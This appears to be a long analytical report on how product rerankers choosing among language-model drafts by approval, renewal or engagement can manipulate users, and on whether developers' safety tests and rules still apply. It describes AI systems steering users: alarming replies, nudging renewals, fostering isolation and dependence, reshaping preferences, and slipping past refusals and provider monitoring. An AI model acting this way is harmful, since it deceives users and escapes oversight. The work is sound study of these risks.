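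Accuracy here is an independent reviewer's grade for whether the reply is true and covers what matters to the decision. The other two scores are the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of a renewal. A reranker that selects for accuracy shows draft A, one that selects for approval shows B, and one that selects for renewal shows C. Everything in C could be true, but it leaves out the five visits.

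Draft A may well change what the subscriber does, but that effect played no part in the choice, because the draft's accuracy grade would have been the same if the subscriber had ignored it. The approval score does depend on the subscriber's state, but it tracks how they feel about the reply, whereas the renewal score tracks what they buy.

If the subscriber instead opened the course every day, Draft A would be false, and an accuracy score would favour a reply that recommends renewing. A renewal score would probably favour the same sort of pitch in both cases, because its target doesn't depend on whether the course is worth the money.

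Mixing the renewal and accuracy scores may not stop the assistant from showing draft C. If renewal gets weight $v$ and accuracy gets $1-v$, C wins once $v$ passes about 0.36. The company could truthfully say that accuracy counts for 60% of the score and renewal for 40%, and its assistant would still show C.

### Means, side effects and goals

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal-diagram test that fits this example well. It determines whether the effect on the user is a means to a higher score or a side effect. *Agent Incentives* (2021) applies the test to a recommender that is rewarded for clicks and so has an incentive to shift users' opinions. The proposed remedy is to reward *predicted* clicks, so that changing users' opinions no longer increases the reward.

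*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out that this remedy works only if the prediction excludes the effect of changing opinions. The headache app fails this condition because its prediction of who writes back already includes any worry that the reply causes.

The test identifies systems that optimize the user, but not which of them are objectionable. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of a system that orders maths exercises to improve learning, which has to influence what students believe to be useful at all. They note that some researchers would count all intentional influence as manipulation. That definition seems far too broad if it includes maths tutoring.

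Perhaps the difference depends on whose goal the system is scored on. Students want to learn maths, whereas the subscriber never asked for help spending £96. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people directly what they want, for instance how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month. But the goal doesn't determine whether the means are honest, since a seller can pursue its own profit by giving honest advice and someone can pursue another person's goal dishonestly.

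The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but feels tempted to go back. Her friend Irving manipulates her into staying away. Many people would think Irving was right, all things considered, and still wish he had found another way. The philosopher Massimo Renzo explains this by saying that Irving treats Tonya's happiness as his goal without treating her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

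### Would the user accept the method?

An influential account by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defines manipulation as hidden influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues hold a similar view, in which someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't.

Nagging is a problem for the view that manipulation must be covert. A teenager who nags for a phone and a relative who guilt-trips both hide nothing, yet people commonly call them manipulative. Nagging isn't coercion either under the definition that Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite, which requires leaving the target only one acceptable option. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes a sensible middle position by treating covertness as a proxy for manipulation that is useful but sometimes wrong.

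A better test is whether the user would endorse the method if the operator explained it. Most subscribers would probably accept the explanation for draft A, "we chose this because it fits your records", but resent the one for draft C, "we chose the line about losing your progress because people who read it renew more often". The test also applies to nagging, which is unwelcome even though users can see it.

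Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest also asking people whether they approve of a change after it has happened. This is useful, but Alice, whose assistant soothed her until she stopped caring about her diet, would have approved afterwards. Her answer counts for more if the operator gets it before the influence begins.

The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that people who value their autonomy would reject all manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it. This is a problem for the claim that manipulation is always wrong, but less so for asking whether people endorse how they are influenced, because they can endorse being charmed.

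### Reasons as levers

Another way to draw the distinction is by how the system influences the user. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes rational persuasion as having transparent goals and succeeding only if the evidence holds up under the person's scrutiny. It describes harmful manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening the person's ability to reason.

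Many ordinary cases fall between informing people and manipulating them. A graphic picture of a smoker's lungs may tell a smoker nothing new, but it isn't obviously manipulative. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) concedes that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says researchers still disagree about how to draw it.

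A manipulator can also use good evidence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can list real recent crashes. The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". This almost literally describes a reranker that selects for renewal, which shows the user the highest-scoring argument whether it is sound or misleading.

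The reranker doesn't assess whether arguments are sound, and philosophers disagree about whether such a system can manipulate people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that tries out content and notifications and keeps whatever increases a target behaviour. One could say that the algorithm can't manipulate anyone because it has no intentions, or that it manipulates only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk avoids this problem by defining manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method reveals reasons to them. By that definition, an operator that selects replies that increase renewals and never checks how those replies work seems to be manipulating users.

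The renewal reranker will sometimes show the same reply that an accuracy reranker would have shown. Under Klenk's account, that reply is still manipulative, which is odd because it is hard to see how it wrongs the user. The charge of manipulation makes more sense when applied to how the operator chooses replies than to each reply.

Other philosophers would drop the search for a definition. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no sharp boundary and isn't typically bad, because it helps so much of social life go smoothly. Sophie Gibert thinks manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. On her view, we should ask whether the person in the subscription example, having asked for advice, has a right to get it. Even if one of these views is correct, draft C is no better, and an operator can ask whether its users would endorse its methods without first defining manipulation.

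### Persuasion that the user asked for

Someone who asks a coach to help them stop smoking is asking to be influenced. The coach then has good reason to reduce their desire for an evening cigarette, because doing so serves their goal. Carroll, Chan and colleagues agree that people can meaningfully consent to this kind of influence.

But consent to the aim doesn't cover every method. The smoker would presumably expect blunt reminders of why they wanted to quit, but not a frightening statistic the coach made up. The smoker may also withdraw consent. If they say "leave me alone" during a craving, the coach has to decide whether to follow that request or the earlier one. The smoker could settle this beforehand, for example by agreeing that any request to stop the coaching takes effect the next morning.

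*A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers Towards the Decision to Quit* (Ali, Mahmood et al., 2025) tested a coach of roughly this kind. The coach was GPT-4o with a prompt refined with clinicians, and 106 smokers talked to it for about 19 minutes on average. A week later, their confidence that they could quit had risen by 1.7 points on a 0–10 scale. The study had mostly selected people with low initial confidence, so some of the rise could be regression to the mean.

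These smokers were also paid volunteers from a research platform who hadn't sought help quitting. Taking part in a study gives some consent, but less than asking for help would.

The coach's safety layer worked somewhat like a reranker. A second copy of GPT-4o checked each reply for harm, such as encouragement to smoke, and the software generated a replacement for any reply that failed, up to five times. This layer considered a reply's likely effect on the smoker only to reject harmful replies. An operator that generated twelve replies and picked the one most likely to raise the smoker's confidence would be optimizing the smoker much harder. That might still be fine if the smoker had asked for it. Choosing replies to increase return visits would be harder to defend, because a person who has quit may no longer need the app.

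### When the goal itself is unsettled

Ali and colleagues used *motivational interviewing*, a counselling method in which clients work out their own reasons to change. The counsellor listens for talk in favour of change and encourages it. *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a paper on using the method in veterinary practice, calls it deliberately directional and says the ethical question is how consciously practitioners use their influence and for what purposes.

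Critics worry that motivational interviewing, by encouraging only one side of someone's thinking, can play down good reasons on the other side. *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care* discusses this objection, which it takes from Black and Forsberg. One defence is that even skilled counsellors often fail to change people, which fits the theory that the method works only on motivation clients already have. But as the paper says, showing that some people weren't manipulated doesn't show that nobody was. *Ten things that motivational interviewing is not*, by the method's founders, denies that the method is a way of tricking people into doing what they don't want to do.

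Steering smokers toward quitting is easy to justify, because most smokers would endorse it. Steering is much harder to justify when a therapist bot's user can't decide whether to leave a marriage. If the bot encourages every sentence in favour of leaving, it has already made the decision and is leading the user to it. A bot that selects replies by how calm the user feels has a different problem, because the user may feel calmest when they stop thinking about the marriage. The bot would do better to help the user examine both options and to use a score that doesn't depend on which one they choose.

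### A tutor, a salesman and a clear explanation

A tutor that selects for understanding optimizes the student, and nearly everyone would endorse that. The trouble is in measuring understanding. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, scored candidate replies by

$$\lambda y + (1-\lambda)\, r,$$

where $y$ is the predicted chance that the student's next answer will be right and $r$ is a grade for good teaching. They used the scores to train a small model. With equal weights, the predicted chance of a right answer rose to 65%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and the teaching grade was almost the same as GPT-4o's.

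The trained tutor achieved this mainly by asking easier, more concrete questions. One student had muddled the profit on strawberries that a shop buys by the dozen and sells by the half dozen. GPT-4o told the student to recalculate the total profit, while the trained tutor asked for 50 divided by 2. Small steps are often good teaching, but a student could get each one right without seeing how they fit together. Giving more weight to right answers generally lowered the teaching grade, which suggests that the two goals can conflict. The study involved no real students, so we can't tell from it which tutor would have taught them more.

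A sales assistant that introduces itself as one has disclosed whose goal it serves, but not its methods. In the bookshop experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made little difference to what people bought. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan thinks that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a relationship, which seems a good guide here. Shoppers expect a salesman to praise the goods, but not to have tried thousands of phrasings on people like them and kept the ones that worked on anxious buyers. An assistant could introduce itself honestly and still fail by this standard if the shop would rather not explain how it picks its replies.

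Choosing an explanation for its clarity also aims to change the user's state, since a clear explanation is one the user understands. It differs from choosing draft C because a person who understands an argument is better able to reject it. A reranker that selects for clarity should therefore favour a clear case for cancelling as readily as a clear case for renewing. But if the operator measures clarity by asking users whether they found the explanation clear, it is selecting for approval again.

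## Would a different selection target remove the pressure?

An operator can change a reranker's target without changing the rest of the product. But once the operator measured clarity by asking users, the target rewarded approval again, so a target's name is a poor guide to what it rewards. An operator can apply the test that Farquhar and colleagues use for training, which is to check whether a reply can raise its score by changing what the user believes, feels or wants.

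### Correctness and completed tasks

A *verifier* is a program that checks an answer without consulting the user, for example by running code against a set of tests. A reply can't pass by pleasing anyone, so selecting replies with a verifier doesn't favor them for their effect on the user.

Verifiers work best where user reactions do the least harm. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software development. A program can test code but not marriage advice. For health questions, an operator could train a score on doctors' grades instead.

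A verifier also can't choose between correct drafts. In the headache example, all four drafts were accurate. If the app picks at random among the drafts that pass, no pressure remains. If it picks the one the user is most likely to answer, it behaves exactly as before, and the operator can truthfully say that every reply passed a correctness check.

Selecting for task completion avoids the pressure just as well when the evidence doesn't come from the user, as with a confirmed flight booking. But many products have to infer completion from the user's behaviour. A support bot might count a problem as solved when the customer stops writing, so a reply that makes the customer give up would count as a success.

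### Judgement after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people judge an assistant after learning how its advice turned out. They trained two versions of a small Llama model as shopping assistants, with a larger model playing the customer. The customer judged one version's service as soon as the conversation ended, and the other's after learning how the purchase had turned out.

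Two hundred people then shopped with one of the two versions. Each had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and had to ask the assistant which products met it. They rated the assistant after deciding what to buy, and again after those who had bought a product learned whether it met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgement | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
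| Rating straight after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Buying an unsuitable product counted as −1, buying nothing as 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product as 1. The first row matters most for an operator because the two assistants got almost the same immediate ratings. A company that watched only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the assistant that served its customers better.

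Liang and colleagues changed the model's weights, but a reranker could use the same idea. For each draft $y$, it would predict the user's decision $d$ and score the draft by

$$\sum_d P(d \mid x, y)\, V(d),$$

where $V(d)$ is the estimated value of that decision. The software estimates $V$ without reading the draft, so a rosy description of a bad television can't make buying it look better. The estimate may still be wrong, but the assistant can't change the error by choosing its words.

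A draft's score would still depend on how it affects the user's decision, however. Suppose renewing the language course would leave the subscriber £75 worse off. With the renewal chances given earlier, the expected loss is about £11 for draft A (the honest one), £30 for B and £45 for C, so the reranker picks A. But a draft that falsely warned of a coming price rise might cut the chance of renewal to 5% and the expected loss to £4, and the reranker would then pick that draft. This score favors any wording that leads the user to a good decision, so it needs a separate check for honesty.

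The researchers also gave the shoppers their requirements, so the assistant could not change what they wanted. Real users can change their minds, and Carroll and colleagues point out that judging everything by a person's final preferences leaves a system free to alter those preferences.

Some people also never notice the harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had acted in ways that weren't their own in 0.018%. Users who had acted this way often expressed regret, but most of those with distorted beliefs kept them, including some who had ended relationships over them. Both figures are probably undercounts, but they suggest that hindsight ratings would miss distorted beliefs, the more common problem.

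### Why a longer horizon cuts both ways

Operators measure retention by counting who is still using the product weeks later, so unlike hindsight ratings, it doesn't require users to rate anything. Like long-term satisfaction, retention is a better guide than an instant thumbs-up, but it is still a user reaction.

Carroll and colleagues use clickbait to show the benefit of optimizing over a longer horizon. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later. A recommender that looks one step ahead always shows it, while one that looks further ahead doesn't. They show the danger with a hypothetical user, Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to love them after some exposure. The system loses 100 points the first time it pushes them on him and gains 100 each time after that. It breaks even over two steps, but over three or more its best plan is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

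They also prove a general version for a simplified setting in which a user's preferences can change once, irreversibly. If the change raises the average score available from then on by any fixed amount, the change is worthwhile over a long enough horizon.

Both effects can occur in the same product. Suppose a teaser at the end of a reply adds 5 points to the headache app's score today but subtracts 1 point on each later day, as the user tires of it. Another reply suggests that the user's friends don't want to hear about headaches. It subtracts 5 points today because it sounds unkind, but adds half a point on each later day because the user now brings every worry to the app. Over $H$ days, the teaser changes the score by $5 - (H-1)$ points and the isolating reply changes it by $-5 + 0.5(H-1)$.

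A one-day target therefore favours the teaser, and a thirty-day target favours the isolating reply. A seven-day target favours neither, but only because of the numbers in this example. An operator wouldn't know the real numbers, which would differ between replies and users.

A long horizon also weakens selection. Someone may read hundreds of replies in a month, so a single reply has little effect on whether they come back, which gives a reward model little to learn from. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this a credit-assignment problem and warn that training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful.

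Meta's experience shows how a company that cares about the long term can end up selecting for a reaction given within seconds. Han and colleagues say that retention is much harder to model than hearts, and they chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them tended to stay. Users whose first-day heart ratio was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in their second week. This is weak evidence that hearts can stand in for retention, since people who liked the assistant from the start may both give more hearts and keep using it.

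### Asking people how they are and what they want

Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer an optional mode designed for long-term well-being, judged by outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's goals. They cite work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but felt no better for it. If that finding holds, neither users' approval nor their willingness to follow advice is a good substitute for measuring well-being itself.

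Broad outcomes such as well-being have to be measured with surveys, and the effects are small. Drawing on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that changes to a feed's ranking typically moved such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,300 people per group by the usual statistical standards. An operator could use surveys to compare two versions of an assistant, but not to choose among four drafts of one reply.

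Reported well-being is also a reaction, and soothing Alice would improve the well-being she reports. Anderson and colleagues use "well-being" to mean how well a person's life goes, which can include the discomfort of hard training, but a survey records how people say they feel.

A narrower question gives a more usable score. Many platforms ask a sample of users whether a post was worth their time and predict the answer for everyone else. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, adding this prediction to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. These survey answers are *stated* preferences, unlike the *revealed* preferences inferred from clicks.

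What users engage with and what they say they prefer can differ a good deal. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) found that Twitter's engagement ranking amplified hostile political posts, and that users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking by stated preference reduced angry and partisan content, but it may also have favoured posts that users already agreed with, which in an assistant would be sycophancy.

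Stated preferences are hard to predict, too. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Under the bell-curve assumptions, using predictions that accurate to choose the best of four drafts would improve the actual answers by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The gain would probably be smaller, because drafts of one reply resemble each other more than posts in a feed do.

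As with Alice, an answer counts for more if the operator gets it before any reply can shape it, for instance by asking at the start, "Do you want to hear it when you're wrong?" But a system that holds people to their first answer can keep them from changing their minds, as Carroll and colleagues show with Charlie, who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that scores its replies by Charlie's initial preferences will encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have questioned them.

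### Approval from people who usually disagree

Twitter's Community Notes feature adds corrections to posts and favours notes that people on opposite sides of an argument both rate as helpful. This filters out notes that succeed only by taking one side. The company's researchers found in 2022 that notes chosen this way were more helpful and better at correcting false information.

A private chat has one reader, so an assistant would have to predict what other people would think of a reply. If a user describes a quarrel with their sister, one draft might have a 90% chance of the user's approval and a 20% chance of the sister's, while another has 70% and 60%. A reranker that scores each draft by the lower of its two chances would show the second draft, which is probably fairer to both.

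This should help against flattery that takes the user's side. It does nothing about charm that works on everyone, such as a warm tone or false confidence, and it helps little with questions that have no sides to take, such as one about a headache.

### Scoring against a user the system never influenced

Another approach keeps the reaction score but corrects it for the recommender's influence on the user's preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) judge each recommendation partly by the preferences the user would have had without the recommender. If a feed has given someone a taste for outrage, showing them more of it doesn't raise this part of the score, because they wouldn't have wanted it without the feed.

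They approximated "without the recommender" by one that picks at random. In a simulation built so that manipulation would pay, they compared a recommender trained only for engagement with one whose score gave equal weight to three kinds of preferences:

| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | Trained for engagement | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
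| Those the user started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those the user would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The engagement-trained system did very well by the standards people held after it had changed them, but its recommendations had slightly negative value by those same people's unchanged standards. The correction reduced engagement by about 30%.

Farquhar and colleagues use a similar method. The designer marks part of the user's state as *delicate*, meaning that its ideal value is hard to specify and that it is easy to harm on purpose. The designer then scores actions as if they left that part alone. To do this, the designer can simulate how it would develop under a trusted policy, assume a rule for how it normally drifts, or freeze it at its present value. In their recommender simulation, all three slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing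 accuracy.

Both papers trained recommenders, but a reranker could score finished drafts in the same way. The headache app would estimate the chance that a user writes back if the reply left them exactly as worried as before. Suppose the alarming draft has a 40% chance of getting an answer, with 12 percentage points due to worry, and a calm draft has a 35% chance, none of it from worry. The corrected scores are 28% and 35%, so the app shows the calm draft.

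The outcome then depends on how accurately the operator estimates those 12 points. If the operator estimates them at 4, the alarming draft still wins, by 36% to 35%. The operator can't get the correct figure from the app's logs, because they contain no users who read the alarming draft and stayed calm. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, even experiments can't identify such effects without further assumptions.

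In Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' version, a designer must estimate how preferences respond to what people see, how preferences turn into choices, and how preferences would have developed anyway. In their simulation, one engagement-trained system scored 7.17 across the three measures combined when evaluated with a learned model of users, but its true score was 3.36. The estimates still ranked that system below the corrected one, and a designer may need only the ranking.

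An operator of a reranker can observe a baseline directly by showing some users a randomly chosen draft at every turn and following how their views and habits develop. The difference between these users and everyone else is the effect of selection, but not of the base policy, which influences both groups.

The designer also has to decide what counts as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues protected users' tastes but not their loyalty, on the reasonable view that a recommender may earn loyalty through good service. In a companion app, however, loyalty may be what needs protecting.

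Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count and find problems with all of them. The most cautious allows influence only if every version of the user, before and after the influence, would prefer it to the system doing nothing. Bob's earlier and later selves disagree about conspiracy theories, so under that rule the system does nothing.

### Would users leave?

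Companies can object that if their product ignores users' reactions, they will lose users to one that doesn't. There is good evidence for this. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Chai's reranker also brought more users back.

But some signals serve both the company and its users. Facebook removed many of the quality signals, including its clickbait filter, from the feeds of a random group. After a month, that group was seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted trashy videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. Cunningham and colleagues say that companies typically test a change for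 one or two weeks before launching it. A company that relied on such tests might have rejected YouTube's change and removed Facebook's quality signals for everyone.

These cases come from social media, where a ranking system chooses among posts by strangers. A good assistant's drafts are more alike than those posts, so changing the target would probably hurt the company less and help the user less.

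Published trials on live assistants have mostly given user reactions more weight in the selection target. When training Meta's assistant, Han and colleagues tried weights of 0.1 and 0.3 for predicted heart reactions, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. The lower weight raised hearts by 9.7% and reduced helpfulness only slightly, but it reduced the safety score about as much as the higher weight did. There seems to be no published trial in which a company removes reactions from a deployed assistant's target and counts the users it loses.

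Good signals don't serve everyone when the user would be better off leaving. Anderson and colleagues note that usage-based pricing and retention goals reward continued use even when less would be better, as when a smoker has quit and no longer needs a coaching app.

### Remove, delay or hide

A different selection target removes the pressure if a reply can't score higher by changing the user. If the user's first reaction doesn't affect the score but a later one can, the target only delays the pressure. A target hides the pressure if its score seems independent of the user's reaction but isn't.

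| Target | How a reply can still gain by changing the user | Effect on the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Verified correctness | It can't, if ties break at random | Removes it |
| Task completion | By making the user give up or report success | Removes it if outside records show completion; otherwise hides it |
| Judgement after the consequences | By steering the decision or changing what the user wants | Delays it |
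| Retention | By making the user dependent | Delays it |
| Reported well-being | By soothing the user | Delays it |
| Stated preferences | By persuading the user before the survey | Hides it, unless the survey comes first |
| Approval across groups | Through charm that works on everyone | Reduces it and hides the rest |
| Reaction corrected by a baseline | Through errors in the estimate, or states left unprotected | Removes it if the estimate is right; otherwise hides it |

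Scoring responses after a delay helps, because many tricks stop working once users have had a week of experience. But when someone is deciding whether to leave a marriage, no verifier can check the answer, and most of the other scores depend on how the person ends up feeling. An operator that wants no pressure at all in that conversation can rank the drafts by outside experts' grades or show one at random.

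## Does a developer's assurance about its model hold for products built on it?

An operator can, in an afternoon, change what its reranker optimizes for without telling the developer whose model writes the drafts. The developer's published test results stay the same, and the operator can keep citing them. How much a user can still learn from those results depends on what the developer tested and what kind of claim it makes.

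### What the tests cover

Developers publish safety results in *system cards*, documents that accompany a new model, or in separate reports. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a manipulation test in which 610 people in Britain gave their opinion on a topic before and after reading about it or discussing it. About seven in ten chatted with a Gemini model that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than its predecessor did. Google concluded that the model was below the company's threshold for dangerous manipulation.

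Google tested hacking differently. It gave the model between 10 and 200 attempts at each cyber challenge and counted the challenge as solved if at least one worked. With 200 attempts, a model that succeeds 1% of the time would pass about 87% of the time. This is a sensible test for hacking because an attacker can also keep trying. The report describes nothing similar for manipulation, and no reranker, memory or tuned prompt. One reason may be that nobody can have the same conversation 200 times. But a reranker can choose among drafts within one conversation, as the one used by Hackenburg and colleagues did.

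*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* gives a fuller account of this kind of test, which Google DeepMind (2026) calls the foundation for how it checks its models for manipulation. The researchers recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India and asked them about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some read cards, and the rest chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which ran under one of two system prompts. Both prompts gave the model a hidden goal, but one instructed it to use particular manipulative tactics, while the other instructed it not to deceive people or make things up.

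The results varied a lot by topic and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, and participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company running a health app in India would learn little from a test on British politics, even if it added no layer of its own. Chai ran its reranker on companion apps, but the researchers left companionship to future work, along with mental health and highly personalized techniques.

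A test result can also depend on how the developer itself runs the model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which also covers harmful manipulation, lists two deployment modes, one with a single agent. A test in one mode may not predict behaviour in the other.

A developer's assurance depends as much on the threshold for harm as on the test. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation level only if its ability to change beliefs and behaviour could reasonably lead to additional harm "at severe scale". For chemical and biological weapons, the framework also has a lower level for harm that is significant but not severe. For manipulation, it has only the severe level, which it describes as exploratory. An app that frightened a few thousand people into buying video consultations would probably fall well below that level.

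### How far a limit on rare replies stretches

Suppose the developer of the headache app's model reports that at most 0.1% of its replies alarm people without a medical reason. The app now draws sixteen drafts per message, and a user sends twenty messages. By the earlier bound on rare replies, the user can see a needlessly alarming reply only if at least one of the 320 drafts is of that kind. With $p$ for the developer's rate, $n$ for the number of drafts and $T$ for the number of turns, the chance is at most

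$$1-(1-p)^{nT},$$

which comes to about 27%. Without the reranker it would be 2%.

| Drafts per turn | One turn | 20 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 7.7% | 33% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 27% | 80% |

These figures assume that the drafts are independent and that the reranker always puts an alarming reply first. Most rerankers would do less damage. The developer's claim therefore still implies a limit on what the app can show, but a much looser one than the figure in the system card.

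To keep the worst case below 1% for a twenty-turn conversation with sixteen drafts per turn, a developer would need a model with a failure rate below about one in 32,000. Showing that with 95% confidence would take roughly 95,000 test replies with no failures. That is a large but feasible number, since outside testers put about 75,000 prompts to Gemini 3 Pro on subjects such as extremism.

An average rate can hide users who face a much higher risk. If one draft in a thousand were alarming overall, but all of those drafts came in response to a kind of message that makes up 1% of the total, a tenth of the drafts for that kind of message would be alarming. With sixteen drafts per message, someone who sent one could then get an alarming reply 81% of the time.

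The calculation also holds only if the operator leaves the prompt unchanged, because a new prompt or a user profile changes $p$. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 8.8% of Gemini's replies about public policy contained a manipulative tactic under the milder prompt and 30.3% did under the harsher one. A reranker that always selected a draft with such a tactic when one was available could produce about the same rise under the milder prompt, from 8.8% to 31%, with four drafts per reply.

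### Influence without a bad reply

A product can influence users without showing any reply that a tester would count as bad. Suppose half of the model's replies about headaches open with the common causes and half with the rare ones, and doctors accept both. A reranker that chooses among four replies and prefers those that open with the rare causes will show one of them 94% of the time. Over twenty turns, the user gets about nineteen such replies instead of ten.

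The rate of unacceptable replies is zero with or without the reranker, so a developer's claim that the model never gives a medically unacceptable answer would still be true. But a claim that people come away from a conversation with a balanced view of their headache may now be false, and no one could tell this from any single reply.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* suggests that reviewers could not reliably judge a model's influence by looking for manipulative tactics in its replies. The harsher prompt more than tripled the share of replies with such tactics, yet usually changed no more minds than the milder one. Conversations in which the model appealed to guilt or fear tended to end with less change, while those in which it maligned other people or encouraged distrust of the person's surroundings tended to end with more. (These are correlations, and the researchers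 did not correct for the number they examined.) A reranker that selects for effect would not necessarily choose replies that look manipulative.

A developer's assurance would be more useful if it included how much the model's drafts for the same message differ in the direction they lean, because a reranker can shift the average further when they differ more. The developer could measure this with little effort by sampling a few dozen replies to each of its test questions. If the drafts hardly differed, it could make a stronger claim about products that rerank them.

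### The case that assurances carry over

Developers can answer part of this concern well. Google tested a model that it had explicitly told to manipulate people, and one might expect an ordinary assistant with a reranker to manipulate them less. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* also states that evaluators try to add scaffolding (software around the model) and extra computation at inference, so that they assess the systems others are likely to build. A developer that did this thoroughly for manipulation would be testing the kind of layers this report covers.

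Models can also refuse. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on subjects such as radicalization. When a model gives consistent replies, a reranker has little to choose between, which may be why Hackenburg and colleagues' reranker added so little to the proprietary models.

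This is fairly convincing for the worst abuses, since someone who wanted to recruit extremists would get little from reranking drafts that are all refusals. But models from different developers vary in what they refuse. In the same test by Kowal and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade, without any trick to get round its safeguards.

Refusal gives less protection against ordinary selling. All five frontier models in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues followed an instruction to steer shoppers covertly. Developers can't simply train models to refuse sales work, because recommending a shop's goods is a legitimate job. They could train models to refuse to hide that they are selling, which would have ruled out the covert instruction. But a reranker sends the model no instruction, so the model has nothing to refuse.

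Testing a model with a harsh prompt does not establish an upper limit on its influence. The harsher prompt in Google DeepMind's study usually did no better than the milder one, and Hackenburg and colleagues' reranker made models more persuasive even when they had already been instructed to persuade. Google acknowledges that others may put far more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than it puts into assessing them. An operator with millions of logged conversations is well placed to make that effort.

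The argument from consistency is the best of these, but consistency depends on the model and the question, and an operator can get around it by varying the prompt between drafts.

### Rules for models and rules for operators

OpenAI's Model Spec gives every rule and instruction a level of authority. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the operator (whom the Spec calls the developer), then the user's. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that some of OpenAI's rules are hard rules, mostly prohibitions, which neither operators nor users can override. One of these prohibits helping a user with a bomb. The policy against abuse has less authority, so a user can override it by asking for a roast. According to OpenAI, most of the Spec is guidelines that operators and users can override.

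All of these rules guide what the model writes. A reranker then chooses among finished drafts, each of which may comply with every rule. The rules don't govern that choice, and neither does Anthropic's constitution for Claude or any other document that guides a model's behaviour. Such documents still matter because they shape the drafts available to the reranker.

Only a rule addressed to the operator can cover the reranker itself. The Spec's introduction, which Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec* reproduces, says usage policies complement the Spec by setting out how OpenAI expects people to use its products, and also mentions testing and monitoring. A usage policy could forbid operators from ranking health advice by how likely users are to reply.

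Such a rule would be harder to enforce than a rule about prompts. An operator sends its system prompt to the provider, so the provider can read an instruction to hide advertising. But the reranker runs on the operator's own servers, and the provider sees only several requests for the same message. An operator that was filtering out mistakes would send the same requests.

The app's choice does leave one trace, because when the user replies, a typical app sends the model the conversation so far, including the draft it chose to show. A provider that kept logs could compare that draft with the discarded ones. Over thousands of conversations, it could tell that an app preferred alarming drafts, though not what score the app used to choose them. The provider would have to read its customers' traffic closely, and many operators and their users would have good reason to object.

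### Training a model for the operator's layer

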